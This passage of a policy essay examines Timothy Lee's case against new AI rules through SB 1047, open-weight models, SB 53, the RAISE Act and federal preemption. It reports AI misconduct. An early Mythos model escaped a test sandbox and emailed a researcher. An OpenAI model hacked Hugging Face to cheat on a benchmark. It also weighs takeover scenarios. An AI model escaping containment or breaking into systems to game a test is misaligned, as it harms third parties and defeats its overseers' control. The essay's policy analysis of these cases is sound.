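A lag of three or four months is much smaller than the split Lee had in mind. But general benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. The Decoder reports that a British government institute found K3 far behind the leading closed models at hacking, and that K3 also lagged in mathematics. One possible explanation is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, which may copy the stronger model's performance on common tasks better than its deeper skills. Hacking was one of the main dangers SB 1047 addressed, and there the gap between open and closed models was wider than the headline scores suggest.

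The gap is also wider for the American companies Williams described. If they cannot use Chinese models, their best choice may be something like Ergo, which is nearly six months behind the frontier instead of three. SB 1047 might have made this worse by discouraging Amazon from releasing Ergo, while doing little about Kimi.

### What a law could do about a model from China

Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could have sued Moonshot but would have struggled to collect a fine from a company based in China. No court order could have recalled weights that people had already downloaded. The bill might not have covered K3 anyway, since a lab with little computing power has a strong incentive to train its models below the bill's thresholds.

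American companies that host the model are easier to regulate. When the weights came out, Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. SB 1047 would have given these providers no duties as developers, since they had neither trained nor modified the model, but a different law could require hosts to screen customers or block dangerous requests.

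Such a law would do more than it might seem, because few people can run these models themselves. Kimi K2 Thinking was a download of more than 600 gigabytes, and a compressed version ran at half a token per second on one enthusiast's personal computer. K3 has nearly three times as many parameters. An ordinary criminal would need someone else to host the model, but a foreign government or a well-funded gang would not. Hosts outside the United States could also ignore the law.

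Moonshot also could lose income in America. Its license requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. California could threaten that income, which gives the state a little leverage over the company, but only over future releases.

K3 strengthens Lee's practical case against SB 1047, since the bill would have burdened American developers most while the best open-weight models came from elsewhere. K3 does not show that releasing such models is safe. But even if models became dangerous enough for Lee to favor banning their release, neither California nor Congress could enforce the ban in China. The chip controls affect Chinese developers before they train a model, which is one reason people who worry about catastrophic risks often support the controls.

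A delay of a few months could still be useful. In April 2026, after Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding software flaws, the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor spoke with Lee and Williams on AI Summer. He argued that earlier automated bug-finding tools had raised similar alarm but ultimately helped defenders more than attackers. Lee made a similar argument about hacking in 2024. The argument is more convincing if defenders get the strongest tools first, as they do when open-weight models trail closed ones, and use the time to fix their software.

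### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In the summer of 2026, officials in Washington "debated a ban" on open-weight models "and declined it", according to Mozilla, which also reported that a major American lab had returned to releasing weights in the same six weeks. No article by Lee on either this dispute or the chip controls has turned up.

A federal ban could have gone further than any California law by stopping American companies from hosting or using Kimi. It would have had little effect on the many firms that already avoid Chinese models, but startups that depend on cheap open-weight models would have lost the best ones, while the rest of the world kept them. Xi Jinping, China's president, called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai in 2026. Dean Ball told Lee in February, after attending an AI summit in India, that countries such as India, Indonesia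 and Nigeria wanted affordable open-source models, so Xi has an audience for that message. If American companies also had to stop publishing weights, those countries would have even more reason to build on Chinese models.

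## Lee's default against new AI rules, and the laws passed since

On March 14, 2025, in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, Lee looked beyond SB 1047 and asked what policymakers should do if they ought to take AGI seriously. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Lee was responding to a podcast in which his former boss, Ezra Klein, interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. Buchanan thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade.

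Most of Lee's article is paywalled, but *How should AI be regulated?*, a response in the newsletter Computing and Society, quotes its central question: "What if the best AI policy is no AI policy?" According to the response, Lee argued that regulations are costly and tend to slow technology down, so it may be best not to regulate while nobody knows what they are regulating.

A comment under the response, apparently by Lee, though this is unconfirmed, states the position more exactly. The commenter considered no regulation a "default assumption" until someone made a compelling argument for something else, not necessarily the right policy for every area of AI. The commenter had not found most proposals so far very convincing.

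This default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new rule, but leaves room for rules that meet it. It fits Lee's earlier writing, in which he praised parts of Biden's order and agreed that strict regulation would be right if large models threatened humanity's existence. However, the default treats doing nothing as the safe choice, which is reasonable when harm builds slowly and lawmakers have time to react, but much less so when the first convincing evidence might be a disaster.

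The Computing and Society writer agrees with Lee that "AI" is too vague to regulate and would rather have rules for particular products. Andrew Ng compares AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. It makes more sense to regulate blenders and bombs than motors. But the writer thinks government can be useful before the products exist, by bringing companies together to agree on standards, much as competing railroads might agree on a track width. One candidate is watermarking, which would let teachers detect essays written by chatbots, but no company will do it unless its rivals do too.

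Lee could accept most of this, since a voluntary standard restricts nobody. But standards work best when every company gains from agreeing. If a safety measure is expensive and mainly protects outsiders, someone has to enforce it, and then it becomes the kind of rule Lee wants people to justify.

Other critics think waiting would leave no time to build the institutions that strict rules need. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, makes a similar argument in *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to start with transparency laws and use the evidence they produce to write tougher ones, but Transformer argues that such gradual steps don't fit his own timeline for catastrophic AI. If that timeline is right, the argument applies even more strongly to a default of no rules. Lee is less certain about timing, but he expects enough progress over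 the next decade that people should start taking superhuman AI seriously, and a government can take years to hire experts and write rules.

### Locking down the physical world

Writing about Biden's order in Understanding AI in 2023, Lee said that trying to prevent the development or spread of powerful AI "seems hopeless". He preferred instead to limit the damage people can do with it by "locking down the physical world".

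Lee thought biology labs were a great place to start. Someone who uses AI to design a more dangerous virus still has to get the genetic material made, and the lab that makes it can check whether the sequence is dangerous. The check works whether the customer got the design from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

In *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, published in the fall of 2024, Lee repeated his earlier advice that computers controlling power plants and pipelines should be "air gapped", or kept on a physically separate network run by workers on site. Armies should keep people in control of drones and other weapons. He noted that these precautions also protect against terrorists and foreign governments, with or without AI. The article was mostly about the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who make the same point about pandemics, since better lab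 security would also prevent accidental leaks.

All of these are regulations, so Lee's default is against rules for AI models specifically. He has not said why lab screening meets his burden of proof and SB 1047 did not, but a likely reason is that screening would be worth having even if AI turned out to be disappointing.

Safeguards on models are still necessary even with physical defenses. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) lists among one week's headlines that Anthropic had blocked a possible attempt to make biological weapons with its AI. Anthropic could step in because it ran the model. If the user had downloaded an open-weight model, there might have been no company able to refuse, and lab screening would have mattered more. That is a strong argument for Lee's proposal, though it does not justify relying on the proposal alone.

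### Why Lee doubts an AI takeover

Lee's preference for physical defenses is easier to justify if AI is unlikely to seize power. In the fall of 2025 he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. He divided their argument into three claims: people are on course to build superhuman AI, it will gain great power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to make it use that power for good.

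Lee accepted more of this argument than many skeptics do. He thought people who dismissed superhuman AI as too far away were complacent, and he agreed that engineers can't design models that will predictably follow human instructions or values. He thought the claim about power was the weakest part of the argument.

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligent AI could "crack the secrets of DNA" in under a week and then design new forms of life. Lee replied that living things are too complex for anyone, however clever, to predict fully, so the AI would have to run slow experiments like everyone else. He thought the same was true of wars and elections.

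He also rejected comparisons with chess because chess players start with equal forces, while a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge because only governments had the enormous resources needed to use the scientists' ideas.

People would have AI on their side too. Someone who plays chess against a computer can run a copy of the same program, follow its advice and win about half the time. So Lee thought the important question was whether the best AI could become much smarter than people advised by the second-best.

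Lee's concession about training raises a problem for this argument. If engineers can't predictably make a model do what people want, people may not be able to be sure that their AI adviser is on their side. Lee answers that prompting and fine-tuning can give copies of a model different goals, and that rival labs will probably have models of similar ability within months. That would help if the models fail in different ways, but models built with similar methods might share flaws.

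Commenters on an earlier Understanding AI essay about AI takeover raised other problems. They suggested that an AI could earn money at remote jobs and hire people to act for it, or take over a warehouse where workers already pack whatever the computer tells them to. Lee appears to have replied that an AI with a trillion dollars would still struggle to build an army in secret, since factories need permits and workers would get suspicious. In another reply that appears to be his, he accepted that AI would be dangerous if people put it in charge of everything, and that they might lack the discipline not to.

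So Lee's confidence depends partly on people following his advice. One reader thought that keeping AI out of physical work, as Lee advises, would mean giving up much of what AI could add to the economy.

### AI-assisted hacking in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a serious test of Lee's view of hacking. Williams reported in *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* that the model found thousands of serious software flaws, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that people had missed for 27 years. The thousand runs that found this and several other OpenBSD bugs cost $20,000. In a test on part of the Firefox browser, Mythos built a working attack 72 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for Anthropic's previous best model. The test left out some of Firefox's defenses, and most of the successes relied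 on two bugs that Mozilla has since patched.

Anthropic researchers also asked an early version of Mythos to escape from a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access and email one of them, which it did. The incident supports Lee's advice about power plants, because a software barrier can fail in ways that a missing cable can't. But browsers and bank websites have to be online, so an air gap can't protect them. Someone has to find and fix their flaws before an attacker uses them.

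In *Six principles*, Lee relayed Narayanan and Kapoor's view that bug-finding tools favor defenders, and some of the evidence since then supports it. Gwern's *'Claude Mythos AI' directory* lists a report on using Mythos to secure Firefox, with a note that April brought more security bugs than the previous 15 months combined. But when Anthropic announced Mythos, 99 percent of the bugs it had found were still unpatched. Defenders have to get a fix onto every machine, because an attacker needs only one without it. Anthropic limited the model to about 50 companies and organizations to give defenders a head start, so the precautions covered access to the AI as well as the physical world.

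Attackers were already benefiting from weaker models. According to Williams, one hacker used Claude to help steal the Mexican government's records on millions of taxpayers and voters, and Russian hackers used AI tools to breach more than 600 firewalls. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* argues that AI has made attacks faster and cheaper without changing what they look like, and that moderately skilled attackers gain the most. That is close to the ordinary, non-existential danger Lee had predicted, though such danger can still be large.

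The federal response has partly followed the approach Lee recommended. Trump's June 2026 order created a clearinghouse that is meant to protect potential targets of cyberattacks and does not restrict AI models. Its job is to coordinate AI-assisted scans for software flaws and distribute patches to hospitals, banks and utilities, as Hayes, Jolson and colleagues explain in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

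In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills, and nobody had explicitly asked them to attack a real company, according to *An OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face to help it cheat on a benchmark*, published in Understanding AI. Alan Woodward, an expert quoted by Scientific American, denied that the agent had really run amok, since it was pursuing the goal its testers gave it. His objection matters for theories of AI motives, but it doesn't change what happened to Hugging Face.

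The defense went roughly as Lee would have hoped, at least after the AI agent had broken in, because people advised by another AI were able to cope with it. Hugging Face used AI to respond, and Alderson notes in *The first known runaway AI agent* that the company called open-weight models essential to detecting and understanding the attack.

The origin of the attack is harder to fit into Lee's approach. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out that the models behind the summer's incidents were unreleased, and that testing them also led to attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States. They cite a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. They want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research.

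A rule about containing models during tests may be the best candidate yet for meeting Lee's burden of proof, though no statement from him saying so has turned up. The harm has already happened, and the responsible company is easy to identify. The rule wouldn't require anyone to guarantee the safety of a copy that a stranger has modified, or to stop the spread of AI. Its supporters would still have to show that it prevents more break-ins than companies would prevent on their own out of embarrassment.

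### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California and New York have passed laws that require much less of developers than SB 1047 did. No comment by Lee on either law was found, nor any 2026 statement showing that he had changed his mind about regulation, so judging how far the laws meet his objections requires some inference.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes it as the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI systems. Its main duties, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), require developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. The table's SB 53 thresholds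 and fines come from Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOPs that cost over $100 million to train | Developers with models above 10^26 FLOPs and revenue over $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms | Publish safety plans and report incidents |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of training cost, or 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

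SB 53 mostly avoids Lee's main objection. Meta could publish a safety framework and report incidents whether or not it released a model's weights, and none of the duties Goodwin lists requires a company to guarantee the behavior of copies it has never seen. The revenue test also addresses one of Lee's concerns about Biden's order by protecting small companies that fine-tune someone else's giant model.

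SB 53 only partly addresses his complaint that SB 1047 might end up covering nothing. It has no test based on training cost, so cheaper computing will not remove models from the law, but better algorithms could. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26-FLOP model four years later with an eighth of the computing, which would fall below the threshold. The law requires an annual review of its definitions, but the state's technology department can only recommend changes for the legislature to adopt.

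Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, see SB 53 as a way to generate evidence. That could matter a lot for a position like Lee's. If supporters of strict rules have to prove their case, and AI companies hold most of the relevant facts, a disclosure law gives those supporters a fair chance to do it. The Reason Foundation worries that the quarterly summaries of companies' internal risk assessments could become an uninformative formality.

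New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, also mainly a transparency bill, in June 2025. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* called it arguably more ambitious than SB 53 because it would have mandated safety testing. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, objected that it wrongly treated AI models as the key place to ensure safety. Lee had made a similar objection to SB 1047.

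Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing with legislators to amend it heavily. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) finds only minor differences between the New York and California laws. A company that complies in California should therefore have little extra to do in New York, which weakens the argument that state laws create an unworkable patchwork.

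### Preemption and the federal bills

Republicans in Congress tried to stop such laws before either state had finished. Their 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium that would have barred states and cities from enforcing most of their AI laws. The original moratorium offered no federal rules to replace the state ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Congress removed it before passing the bill. That November, House Republicans considered using the annual defense bill for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, as Alvarez (2025) recounts in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*.

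Lee's skepticism of AI rules does not commit him to supporting a moratorium on state laws. He would accept a rule if someone made a compelling case for it, and a moratorium would have blocked good and bad state laws alike for ten years. But he might well prefer one federal law to fifty state ones, since he said in 2023 that he would rather see Congress take the lead on AI than the president.

Dean Ball, Lee's podcast co-host, is more committed to preemption. He has warned about overregulation by states almost since he started his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, where he proposed a federal statute to preempt state AI rules in *Be It Enacted*. He also worries about federal delays. In June 2026, Willison quoted Ball's argument that developers recoup much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, so every week of delay hurts them. Anyone who wants a mandatory review before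 release would have to show that it justifies the delay.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Three months later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the bill would adopt transparency rules like California's and New York's, provide for outside audits and give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. Funding government expertise would restrict nobody, and it would help answer the complaint that waiting to regulate leaves institutions unprepared.

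Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought that, as written, it would preempt state laws so broadly that it would do more harm than good. Trahan and Obernolte also introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, described as essentially a federal version of SB 53 and RAISE.

Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, relies on disclosure like SB 53, so it too would mostly avoid Lee's main objection to SB 1047.
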